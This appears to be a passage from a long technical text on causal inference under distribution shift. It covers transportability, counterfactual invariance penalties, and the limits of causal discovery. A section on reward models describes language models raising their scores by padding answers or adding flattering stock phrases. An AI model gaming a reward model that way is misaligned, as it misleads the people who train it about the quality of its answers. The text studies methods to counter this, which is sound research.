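A selection diagram records assumptions of this kind. It is a causal graph for both populations with extra nodes, drawn as squares and labelled S. An arrow from an S node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the populations, either in its equation or in the distribution of its noise term. In the age example, S points to age. In the first language example it points to language skill, and in the second to age, which is unmeasured. (The name is slightly misleading, because the S nodes represent differences between populations and not the selection of people into a sample.)

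In the clinic example, the diagram for hospitals A and B would have S nodes pointing to the disease and to the scanner mark. As in ordinary causal graphs, the missing arrows matter most. If we omit an arrow from S to the shadow, we assume that the disease produces shadows in the same way at both hospitals. If S pointed to every variable, the hospitals would share no mechanisms, and data from one would be useless at the other.

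Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect *transportable* if observations and experiments on the source population, together with observations of the target population, determine it uniquely in every pair of models that fits the diagram. This is easy to see in two special cases. An effect is *trivially* transportable if observations of the target population are enough to determine it, and *directly* transportable if it is the same in both populations. For example, if the cities differ only in who chooses to take the drug, S points only to X, and the effect is directly transportable because the trial assigned the drug at random.

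### Deriving a transport formula

Deriving a formula takes ordinary probability and the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions:

1. Drop an observed variable that carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Replace an intervention do(x) with the observation x if no confounding between X and the outcome remains.
3. Drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

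The analyst checks whether a rule applies by testing for d-separation in a version of the graph with certain arrows deleted. With two populations, the effect in New York is P(y | do(x), s), where s stands for being in New York. The effect is transportable if the rules can turn this expression into one in which s appears only in terms without a do. The terms without s then come from the source population, and the terms with s require only observations of the target population because they contain no do.

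For the cholesterol example, the derivation has four steps:

- P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s), by definition
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) · P(z | do(x), s), by splitting on cholesterol
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s), by rule 1, since the city affects heart disease only through cholesterol
- = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | x, s), by rule 2, since nothing confounds the drug and cholesterol

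The last factor is P\*(z | x), which completes the formula.

In larger graphs, a formula can also save work by showing which measurements nobody needs. Suppose the treatment affects a variable W, which affects Z, which affects Y, and only the mechanism for Z differs. For one such diagram, Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P(w | do(x)) · P\*(z | w)

The researchers then need only the relation between W and Z from the target population.

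Failing to derive a transport formula does not prove that none exists. *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) gave a recursive procedure for finding formulas, but it misses some transportable effects. *Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gave a procedure that finds a formula whenever one exists. The journal version, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013), sets out the algorithm in full. The algorithm breaks the effect into pieces and tries to take each piece either from the source experiments or from observations of the target. It fails only if the diagram contains an *s-hedge*, a structure in which hidden confounders connect the treatment to a group of variables whose mechanisms may differ between the populations. The do-calculus is therefore complete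 for this problem, meaning that if its rules can't produce a formula for an effect, no method can without further assumptions. Assuming linear equations, for instance, may still make the effect transportable.

### An effect that cannot be transported

The smallest failure has a treatment X that affects Y, a hidden variable U that affects both, and an S node pointing to Y. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that this effect is not transportable by constructing two models that agree on all the available information. In both, U is a fair coin toss (0 or 1) and X := U. S is 0 in the source population and 1 in the target. The models differ in the equation for Y:

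- Model 1: Y := X ⊕ U ⊕ S
- Model 2: Y := 1 if S = 1, and otherwise Y := X ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", so X ⊕ U is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are equal.

| Chance that Y = 1 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, observed | 0 | 0 |
| Source, after setting X to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Target, observed | 1 | 1 |
| Target, after setting X to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Researchers could not determine the fourth row even if they knew the first three perfectly. The hidden confounder U and the changed mechanism, marked by the S node, cause this failure together. Without U, researchers could learn the effect from observations of the target, and without the S node, they could learn it from the source experiment.

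Combining results from several populations can sometimes determine an effect that results from any single population cannot. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, a 2012 lecture, Pearl contrasts this approach with conventional meta-analysis, which takes weighted averages of studies and so ends up "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

### Transporting predictions

Prediction involves no treatment, but the same reasoning applies to a purely statistical relation such as P(Y | X). Suppose a new hospital differs from hospital A only in that 60% of its patients smoke instead of 20%. S points to smoking, and the mechanisms for the disease and the shadow carry over:

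P\*(y | r) ∝ P(r | y) · Σ_c P(y | c) · P\*(c)

The disease rate at the new hospital is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 40%, so a patient with a shadow has an 84% chance of being ill, compared with 77% at hospital A. This calculation requires a survey of smoking habits at the new hospital but no diagnoses. The simplest cases of this kind of transport are covariate shift, where S points to the features, and label shift, where S points to the label.

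Pearl and Bareinboim's second reason for transporting statistical relations is precision. If the disease produces shadows in the same way at both hospitals, a developer can pool the hospitals' diagnosed patients to estimate P(r | y), even though the disease rates differ.

### Dropping the mechanisms that may change

A formula with starred terms requires data from the target population, which a developer may not have before deployment. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore look for predictors that work in every population without adjustment. They use a selection diagram to mark what may change.

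In their lung cancer example, aspirin use is an unstable feature because smoking is unrecorded and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers. Chest pain, which the cancer causes and aspirin relieves, is unstable too. A method that only selects features would have to ignore both and give every patient the average risk.

Their *graph surgery estimator* removes the unstable mechanism and keeps the feature. By Bayes' rule, with T for cancer, A for aspirin and C for chest pain, the ordinary prediction is

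P(T | A, C) ∝ P(T) · P(A | T) · P(C | T, A)

Only the middle factor depends on the prescribing policy. Treating aspirin as if someone had set it by intervention deletes that factor:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The model no longer uses aspirin as a sign of smoking, but aspirin still affects how strongly chest pain indicates cancer. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 60% and 5%. A patient with chest pain then has a 31% chance of cancer if they take no aspirin and a 57% chance if they do, because aspirin usually relieves pain from other causes.

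Hidden variables can make such an interventional distribution impossible to estimate from the training data. The algorithm therefore tries every set of conditioning variables, keeps those for which the distribution is identifiable, and chooses the one with the lowest error on held-out data. It finds a stable estimator of this type whenever one exists. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it succeeds in every problem where selecting stable features succeeds, and in some where selecting stable features fails. It can also handle a change in the label's own mechanism, by dropping P(T) and relying on P(C | T, A).

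In simulations of the cancer example, the estimator's error stayed nearly constant as the prescribing policy changed, while the error of ordinary regression grew quickly. But ordinary regression was more accurate when the policy was close to the training policies.

The surgery estimator had mixed results on real data. Subbaswamy and colleagues used it to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. They had to guess the diagram. The estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, and anchor regression was best or tied for best in the other five. In one season the surgery estimator's mean squared error was 54.8, compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression. These results do not show whether the diagram was wrong or the seasons were too similar for a stable estimator to have an advantage.

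### Bounding the error when transport fails

A developer may want to know how badly an existing classifier could do in a new domain. The data and the diagram often don't determine its error there, but they may still limit it. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) calculate the highest error possible under any causal model consistent with the data and the diagram.

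In one example, a label has ten causes and an effect, and a spurious feature shares a hidden cause with the label. In the new domain, the mechanism for the spurious feature changes, while the mechanism for the effect stays the same.

| Features used | Error, first training domain | Error, second training domain | Error, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and spurious feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
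| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effect only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The training errors don't show how poorly the first classifier could perform in the new domain. Its error there depends on a mechanism that no training domain shares, so we can at best find an upper bound on that error.

To find the bound, the method replaces the hidden noise with a finite list of response types. A yes-or-no label with one yes-or-no parent can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the parent, or the opposite. Only the proportions of these types matter, however complicated the noise is. If two domains share a mechanism, they must have the same proportions for it, and the proportions in each training domain must reproduce the data from that domain. The method searches the models that meet these conditions for the one with the highest error. For larger problems, it uses neural networks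 instead of response types, with the same network for a mechanism in every domain that shares it.

Jalaldoust and colleagues tried this on colored handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. The color, red or green, agreed with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other. In the new domain, color may depend on the label in any way at all, but nothing else changes. A classifier's error there is

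Σ_y P(y) · Σ_c P\*(c | y) · P(error | y, c)

The training data supply every factor except P\*(c | y), so the worst domain is the one that gives each label the color on which the classifier makes the most mistakes.

| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization | 95% |
| Group DRO (minimizes the error in the worst training domain) | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 65% |
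| Random guessing | 50% |
| Training on grayscale images | 25% |
| Causal robust optimization | about 25% |

The last method, the paper's own, finds the worst domain for the current classifier, generates images from it, retrains the classifier to do well on all the domains generated so far, and repeats. The first generated domain paired green with one label almost perfectly, so the retrained classifier relied on color and had a worst-case error close to 100%. The second domain reversed the pairing, so a classifier that had to do well on both could only use the shape of the digit.

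This comparison is unfair, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because their method uses a diagram that indicates color is unreliable, while the three standard training methods lack that information. Anyone who has it could convert the images to grayscale and do equally well. The bounds are more informative than the ranking because they show, before anyone has collected an image from a third domain, that a classifier trained on two domains with strong color correlations could be wrong 95% of the time in the third.

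### Where the diagram comes from

Someone must draw the selection diagram before using any of these methods. The missing arrows from S to other variables are claims about how the two populations compare, and data from the source population alone can't test them. Data from the target population can help test some of them, since a developer can check whether a measured distribution has changed. But in the language example, even complete test scores from both cities would not show whether New Yorkers were older or had learned earlier.

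Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than a causal graph of one population. They reply that justifying the use of a result elsewhere always depends on such knowledge, whether or not anyone writes it down. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", listing what might make an extrapolation fail without saying what would make it valid. With a diagram, critics can at least dispute a particular arrow. Bareinboim and Pearl also suggest that causal discovery algorithms could help infer the graph from data when researchers don't know it.

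The reply seems logically right. Someone who applies the Los Angeles average to New York unchanged also assumes something about how the cities differ, and in the age example is wrong by 6 points. But this does not make a wrong diagram less harmful, because the completeness theorem guarantees a correct formula only for the diagram as drawn.

California's cut in class sizes shows how hard it can be to draw the diagram correctly. Teacher qualifications lie on the path from class size to test scores, so an analyst could treat them like cholesterol. The analyst would take the effects of small classes at each level of qualification from the Tennessee experiment (if it had enough variation) and P\*(qualification | class size) from California's records. But the records from before the reform would come from a time when few schools were competing for teachers. The reform changed the relation between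 class size and qualification, and an analyst who had not foreseen the teacher shortage would have had no reason to mark that change in the diagram.

An analyst can add an S node wherever a mechanism might differ between populations, but each added node leaves fewer mechanisms to carry over. If the way people label the digits could also change without limit, annotators in one possible domain would always disagree with the grayscale classifier, raising its worst-case error from 25% to 100%. Jalaldoust and colleagues also acknowledge that causal graphs are hard to specify for text and images. The colored digits are an exception because the researchers added the color themselves and therefore knew which mechanism would change.

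## Removing a known spurious attribute

A developer who cannot draw a full selection diagram may still know of one attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as the scanner mark on an X-ray or the length of a text. If the training data record this attribute, the developer can add a training penalty that discourages the model from relying on it. The right penalty depends on how the attribute, the features and the label are causally connected, and the wrong one can make the model worse.

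### Counterfactual invariance

One way to test a text classifier is to change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned tests of this kind into a definition. Let Z be the attribute, and let X(z) be the features as they would have been if Z had been z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

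f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A developer can check this directly for the scanner mark by erasing the mark and running the model again. Most attributes are harder to edit. For example, nobody can say exactly how an angry customer's review would have read if the customer had been pleased. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of the definition that can be tested with ordinary data.

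Write X⊥ for the part of the features that Z does not affect. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X⊥ alone, so if X⊥ is independent of Z, f(X) must be too. The causal graph determines which independence holds:

- If the label causes the features and a hidden confounder U links the label to the attribute, the path is X⊥ ← Y ← U → Z. Conditioning on Y blocks it, so f(X) is independent of Z given Y.
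- If the features cause the label and U links the label to the attribute, the path is X⊥ → Y ← U → Z. Now Y is a collider, which blocks the path as long as nobody conditions on it, so f(X) is independent of Z.
- If the features cause the label and the link comes from selection S, the path is X⊥ → Y → S ← Z. A dataset of selected cases conditions on S, which opens the path, and conditioning on Y closes it again. So f(X) is independent of Z given Y. (This case also requires that the rest of the features add nothing about Y once X⊥ and Z are known.)

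The clinic contains an example of each of the first two cases, with the hospital as U and the mark as Z, because the shadow is an effect of the label and smoking is a cause. In the pooled data from hospitals A and B:

| | With the mark | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, all patients | 29% | 15% |
| Shadow, patients with the disease | 80% | 80% |
| Smokers, all patients | 20% | 20% |
| Smokers, patients with the disease | 34% | 54% |

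A model that uses only the shadow ignores the mark, yet it flags marked patients about twice as often as unmarked ones because more of them are ill. Requiring equal flagging rates for the two groups would penalize this model. Training could meet the requirement by making the model ignore the shadow, or by making it flag every unmarked patient with a shadow but only about half of the marked patients with one. The second solution uses the mark, which the penalty was supposed to prevent. For a model that uses only smoking, the opposite mistake is to require equal rates among the sick.

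Work on fairness uses the same conditions when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. It calls independence of Z demographic parity and independence of Z given Y equalized odds. The two usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues' result implies that the causal structure determines which one follows from counterfactual fairness, but they leave open whether this settles the ethical question.

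### What the independence does not prove

Both conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance, but neither is sufficient. Suppose half the patients are women, whatever their disease or mark, and an image reveals the patient's sex. A model that flags only marked women and unmarked men will flag half of every group, so it passes both tests. Yet adding or erasing the mark would reverse its prediction for every patient. The tests miss this because they compare distributions, while counterfactual invariance is defined for individual cases. An omitted common cause of Z and the features can also hide an effect of Z. Veitch and colleagues regard the gap between the tests and the definition as a fundamental limit of observational data.

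Their training method adds a penalty, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, computed between the model's outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional version computes the MMD separately for each label and adds the results. The method needs the attribute only during training, and a single training domain is enough.

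If P(Y) and the causal relations stay the same in a new domain, and only the non-causal link between Y and Z changes, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk is also the best invariant predictor in that domain. If the features cause the label, this result needs extra conditions, such as a purely spurious link between Y and Z. The predictor need not be the best overall. In one example, enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore length and detail because enthusiasm affects them, even if they would improve predictions in every domain.

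### Tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In their cleanest test, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes, chosen by coin toss, to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the suffix matched the rating in only 30% of cases, which made it informative. This problem is anticausal, since people write a review to explain their rating. Swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of predicted labels after training with the conditional penalty and 2.8% for the best model trained with the unconditional penalty. The unconditional penalty could make predictions stable, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

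They also used the star rating as a proxy for sentiment and studied two labels that sentiment should plausibly not affect. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is a causal problem, and predicting whether the product is tagged "Clothing" is an anticausal one. For the stress test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. In both problems, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anticausal problem, however, the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive.

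The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and the label changed, though it lowered accuracy somewhat on the training distribution. Without any penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance once the link reversed strongly enough. The researchers created these shifts themselves, partly by setting different thresholds of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews, so P(Y) stayed fixed as the theory requires.

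A third dataset, MNLI, already contained a spurious correlation. Its annotators wrote sentences that contradicted a given sentence, followed from it or did neither, and they often used words like "not" in the contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, while the unconditional penalty did not help.

### Choosing the constraint from the graph

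An attribute can be related to the label in other ways, and several attributes can shift at once. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) distinguish four relations and use d-separation to find the independence condition that a stable predictor must satisfy for each. The four relations include one in which the label causes the attribute, which makes the attribute unstable but not spurious in the sense used here.

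| Relation of attribute A to the label | If the features cause the label | If the label causes the features |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | f(X) independent of A, also given Y | f(X) independent of A, also given Y |
| The label causes A | Independent given Y | Independent given Y |
| A hidden confounder links them | Independent | Independent given Y |
| Selection links them | Independent given Y | Independent given Y |

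If the relevant features also have different distributions in different domains, each condition has to hold within each domain.

Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor that violates its condition will have a different risk in some possible domain. No entry fits every row of the middle column, so a method with one fixed constraint must fail on some datasets. They suggest this is why methods that do well on one benchmark do badly on another. In the right-hand column, however, independence given the label fits all four rows. The theorem therefore matters most when the features cause the label, or when the developer does not know the direction.

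Their algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), takes as input how each attribute relates to the label and applies the matching MMD penalty. They compared it with ordinary training and 14 other methods on images of handwritten digits, toys and birds. The table shows percentage accuracy in an unseen domain, except for the last row, which shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird type and background.

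| Attribute that shifts | Relation to the label | Ordinary training | Best of 14 others | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of digits | Effect | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Rotation of digits | Independent | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Color and rotation | One of each | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Lighting of toys | Effect | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Viewing angle of toys | Independent | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Lighting and angle | One of each | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
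| Background of birds | Effect | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |

CACM gained a lot when the attribute was an effect of the label and almost nothing when it was independent of the label. Part of the gain on digits and toys may come from receiving the color or lighting of each training image, which the other methods did not. On the birds, the other methods had the same information as CACM, and CACM still scored 6 points higher than the others. All the methods were tuned on data that resembled the test domain, which a developer preparing for an unknown domain would not have.

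A comparison of constraints on the images of toys isolates the effect of the causal assumption, because every version was given the lighting. Accuracy was 72.7% with plain independence, 76.2% with independence within each domain, 79.7% with independence given the label, and 85.4% with the correct constraint, independence given both label and domain. Even the wrong constraints beat ordinary training in this comparison. But when the researchers increased the weight of the penalty, accuracy fell below 40% under a wrong constraint and stayed steady under the correct one.

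The evidence on confounding comes only from synthetic data with one relevant feature and one attribute. As the theory predicts, the unconditional constraint did better on these data when a confounder linked the attribute to the label, and the conditional constraint did better when the label caused the attribute or selection linked the two.

A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. Telling the other three relations apart usually requires knowing how the data were generated. Kaur and colleagues classify the hospital as independent of the label in a dataset of tissue images, but the hospital strongly predicted pneumonia in the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied.

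### Reward models that favor length or flattery

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual assumption is

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer long answers, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers. This training itself causes distribution shift, since it pushes answers towards whatever the reward model overrates. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models perform close to random guessing once style no longer indicates which answer is better.

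Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied Veitch and colleagues' penalties to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. The unconditional penalty discourages scores from depending on the spurious attribute across all answers, and the conditional penalty does so separately among preferred and rejected answers. To test for flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, 92.67% of questions had the phrase in all 50 answers. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%.

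The causal graph in their paper implies the unconditional version. But in this experiment they added the phrase according to which answer people had preferred, so the label caused the attribute. According to Kaur and colleagues' analysis, the conditional version is right in that case, which probably explains much of the difference. In the question template, the user also suggests the *correct* answer, so agreeing was not a mistake. The result therefore applies only to the use of a stock phrase, not to a willingness to endorse errors.

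The choice was less clear in their tests on sentiment, where they filtered reviews so that positive ones always mentioned a certain concept, such as food. This is selection, which again favors the conditional version. The conditional version left less bias than the unconditional one for eight of nine concepts. On film reviews that mentioned the concept, however, its average accuracy was 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the unconditional version. Wang and colleagues do not explain this trade-off. They acknowledge that the independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

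Penalties of this kind require a list of attributes to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the attributes that *should* matter. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to name qualities such as factuality and relevance, and to rewrite answers so that one quality gets better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labeled "tie". Neither answer is relevant to that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score.

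With the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, Crome was 87.8% accurate on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that adds training pairs. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. When the reward model scored each answer separately, Crome did worse than the earlier method on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). On a second benchmark, which rewords inputs without changing their meaning, Crome beat the earlier method on up to 21 of 23 kinds of change. It is still far from invariant to these changes, since its accuracy was about 20% lower there than on RewardBench.

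Training on rewritten answers avoids the gap between independence and invariance, but only if the rewriting changes only the intended attribute. Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes perfect edits and spurious attributes that do not depend on the real qualities. In practice, making an answer clearer often changes its length, which is one reason they add ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines this approach by choosing the ties that most affect a reward model's reliance on spurious features.

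In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to split a reward model's representation of an answer into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part, from which training removes anything that predicts preferences. They added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, and to test answers regardless of quality. Their model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model.

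Why this works is unclear. The planted phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so the stated objective does not require excluding it from the "causal" part. Compression may explain much of the effect, because the objective also limits how much information that part can hold. An earlier method that relies on such a limit alone lost only 4.0 points.

Developers can also intervene after training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activity correlates strongly with chosen attributes and suppress those neurons, which make up fewer than 2% of the total. They report that this makes reward models less sensitive to several biases without reducing performance.

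Removing one attribute can make a reward model rely more on others that correlate with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. It also cites a study by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. For some of those prompts, the longer answer is presumably better because it contains more of what the user needs, so a reward model that is invariant to length gives up useful information.

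## What observational data cannot reveal about causes

The right penalty for an unwanted attribute, the right transport formula and the right correction for a shift all depend on the causal graph. The graph cannot be inferred from the training data without further assumptions, however much data there is, and those assumptions are hard to check.

### Two models for one dataset

Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Two structural causal models produce exactly this distribution:

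- X := N₁ and Y := 0.8·X + N₂
- Y := N₁ and X := 0.8·Y + N₂

In both models, N₁ has variance 1 and N₂ has variance 0.36. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the general formula for reversing a linear model with normal noise in this way. No observational sample of X and Y can distinguish the two models, but they predict different results under intervention. Setting X to 1 changes the mean of Y to 0.8 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

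The two models also make different predictions under distribution shift. If N₁ becomes more variable in a new domain, so that the variance of X rises to 4, the best prediction of Y when X = 1 stays at 0.8 in the first model but rises to 1.14 in the second.

If Y := a·X + noise, and a hidden confounder affects both X and the noise, then any value of a can reproduce the same data. The effect of X on Y could even be negative.

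### Markov equivalence

A third variable, Z, can help because a collider at Z implies different independences from a chain or a fork. But the two chains through Z and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply the same independences, so independence tests cannot distinguish these three graphs. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

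This rule fixes the direction of every arrow in the clinic example except one. The arrows from smoking and hospital form a collider at the disease, so neither can be reversed. The arrow between disease and shadow must point to the shadow, because reversing it would create new colliders at the disease. Only the arrow between hospital and scanner mark could point either way, and we know from common sense that the hospital determines the mark.

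The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes a connection whenever it finds a set of neighbouring variables that makes the pair independent. Finally, it marks the colliders and any other directions that follow from them. This avoids searching all possible graphs, of which there are 29,281 for five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten.

But the algorithm assumes there are no hidden confounders. Suppose the clinic's records omit the hospital. The mark is still associated with the disease, and still independent of smoking unless one conditions on the disease. The algorithm would therefore draw a collider at the disease, which wrongly implies that scanner marks cause the disease. A variant called FCI, which allows for hidden confounders, would rule out only that the disease causes the mark. It would leave open whether the mark causes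 the disease or a hidden variable causes both.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general version of this limit. They sort questions into three layers:

- Associations: how likely is Y, given that X = x was observed?
- Interventions: how likely would Y be if someone set X to x?
- Counterfactuals: given what happened to this patient, what would have happened under a different treatment?

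The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two layers. If the observed variables in a model are associated, the same observations can also come from a model in which one hidden variable determines all of them and none affects another.

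Experiments have a similar limit. In a drug trial, half the patients might survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may survive only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case and would have survived without it in the second.

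The theorem compares a model with all other models of the same variables, so an assumption that rules some of them out can make a question answerable, as a selection diagram does for transport. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. It also does not apply to data that already contain the results of interventions.

### Faithfulness

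The PC algorithm relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. This assumption fails when two causal paths cancel. Suppose, in standardized units, that exercise directly lowers weight by 0.4 but raises appetite by 0.5, and each unit of appetite raises weight by 0.8. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which cancels the direct effect, so exercise and weight are uncorrelated. The algorithm therefore removes the edge between them, treats appetite as a collider, and draws an arrow from weight to appetite, when the true arrow runs from appetite to weight.

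The usual defence of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation has probability zero. But with a finite sample, a near-cancellation causes the same errors, because the algorithm can't distinguish a tiny correlation from none. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) worked out how common near-cancellations are. They generated random linear models with ten variables, each connected to two others on average, and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1. Then they looked for correlations (including those conditional on other variables) that were nonzero but smaller than a threshold.

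| Threshold | Models with at least one smaller correlation | Samples needed to detect a correlation of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 400 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | about 40,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 4 million |

(The last column uses a rule of thumb of two standard errors.) Some of these correlations are small only because an arrow is weak, and missing a weak arrow may not matter much. Excluding weak arrows helped in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where many more paths can cancel. The algorithm doesn't need every one of these correlations, and one error doesn't necessarily spoil the whole graph. Still, the problem grows with the number of variables, and ten variables is a small number.

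### Using the shape of the noise

When there are only two variables, independence tests cannot show which one causes the other. Another family of methods assumes *additive noise*, Y := f(X) + E, with E independent of X. Apart from special cases, data from such a model do not fit any additive noise model from Y to X. The best-known exception is the linear model with normal noise, which is why the data could not reveal the causal direction in the example with a correlation of 0.8.

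The thermometer described earlier is also linear, but its noise is uniform, which is enough to identify the cause under an additive noise model. At every true temperature, the reading can be off by up to 1 degree either way, so the errors have the same spread everywhere. If we instead predict the temperature from the reading, the spread of the errors depends on the reading. The temperature can differ from the best estimate by up to 1 degree at a reading of 5, but by only a quarter of a degree at 10.5. The additive noise model therefore fits only if the temperature is the cause.

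Mooij and colleagues describe the test for real data:

1. Fit a regression of Y on X and another of X on Y.
2. Calculate the errors of each regression, preferably on held-out data.
3. Measure how strongly each set of errors depends on the input of its regression. A correlation won't do, since regression removes it by construction, so they use a measure that can detect any kind of dependence.
4. Choose the direction with the weaker dependence.

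They proved that this finds the right direction with enough data, provided that exactly one direction fits an additive noise model. They also collected 100 pairs of real variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature, to test methods on. One of the best methods was right for 63% of the pairs, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC was 0.74. They say that firm conclusions need more pairs.

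Even that modest figure is for a simplified problem, since the method assumes that one variable causes the other and that nothing confounds them. With a suspected spurious feature, we don't know whether there is any causal link at all. Mooij and colleagues do not claim that their methods can distinguish a cause from a variable that is correlated only because of confounding.

Assumptions about the confounding can also help. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, studies a linear model in which many hidden sources mix at random into the features and the label. The error from confounding then has the same distribution as the error from overfitting a small sample, so penalizing large coefficients, as is usually done to reduce overfitting, brings the regression closer to the causal one even with unlimited data. Cross-validation cannot set the size of the penalty, because the held-out data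 are confounded in the same way. Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions.

### How simulated benchmarks misled

Real datasets with a known causal graph are scarce, so researchers mostly test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Around 2018 to 2020, two new algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM, recovered simulated graphs with surprising accuracy. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of this accuracy to a pattern in the simulated data, where a variable's variance tends to be larger the later it comes in the causal order.

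In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own independent noise, so variance accumulates along the arrows. In a chain where every weight and every noise variance is 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and sorting them by variance recovers the causal order. Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice.

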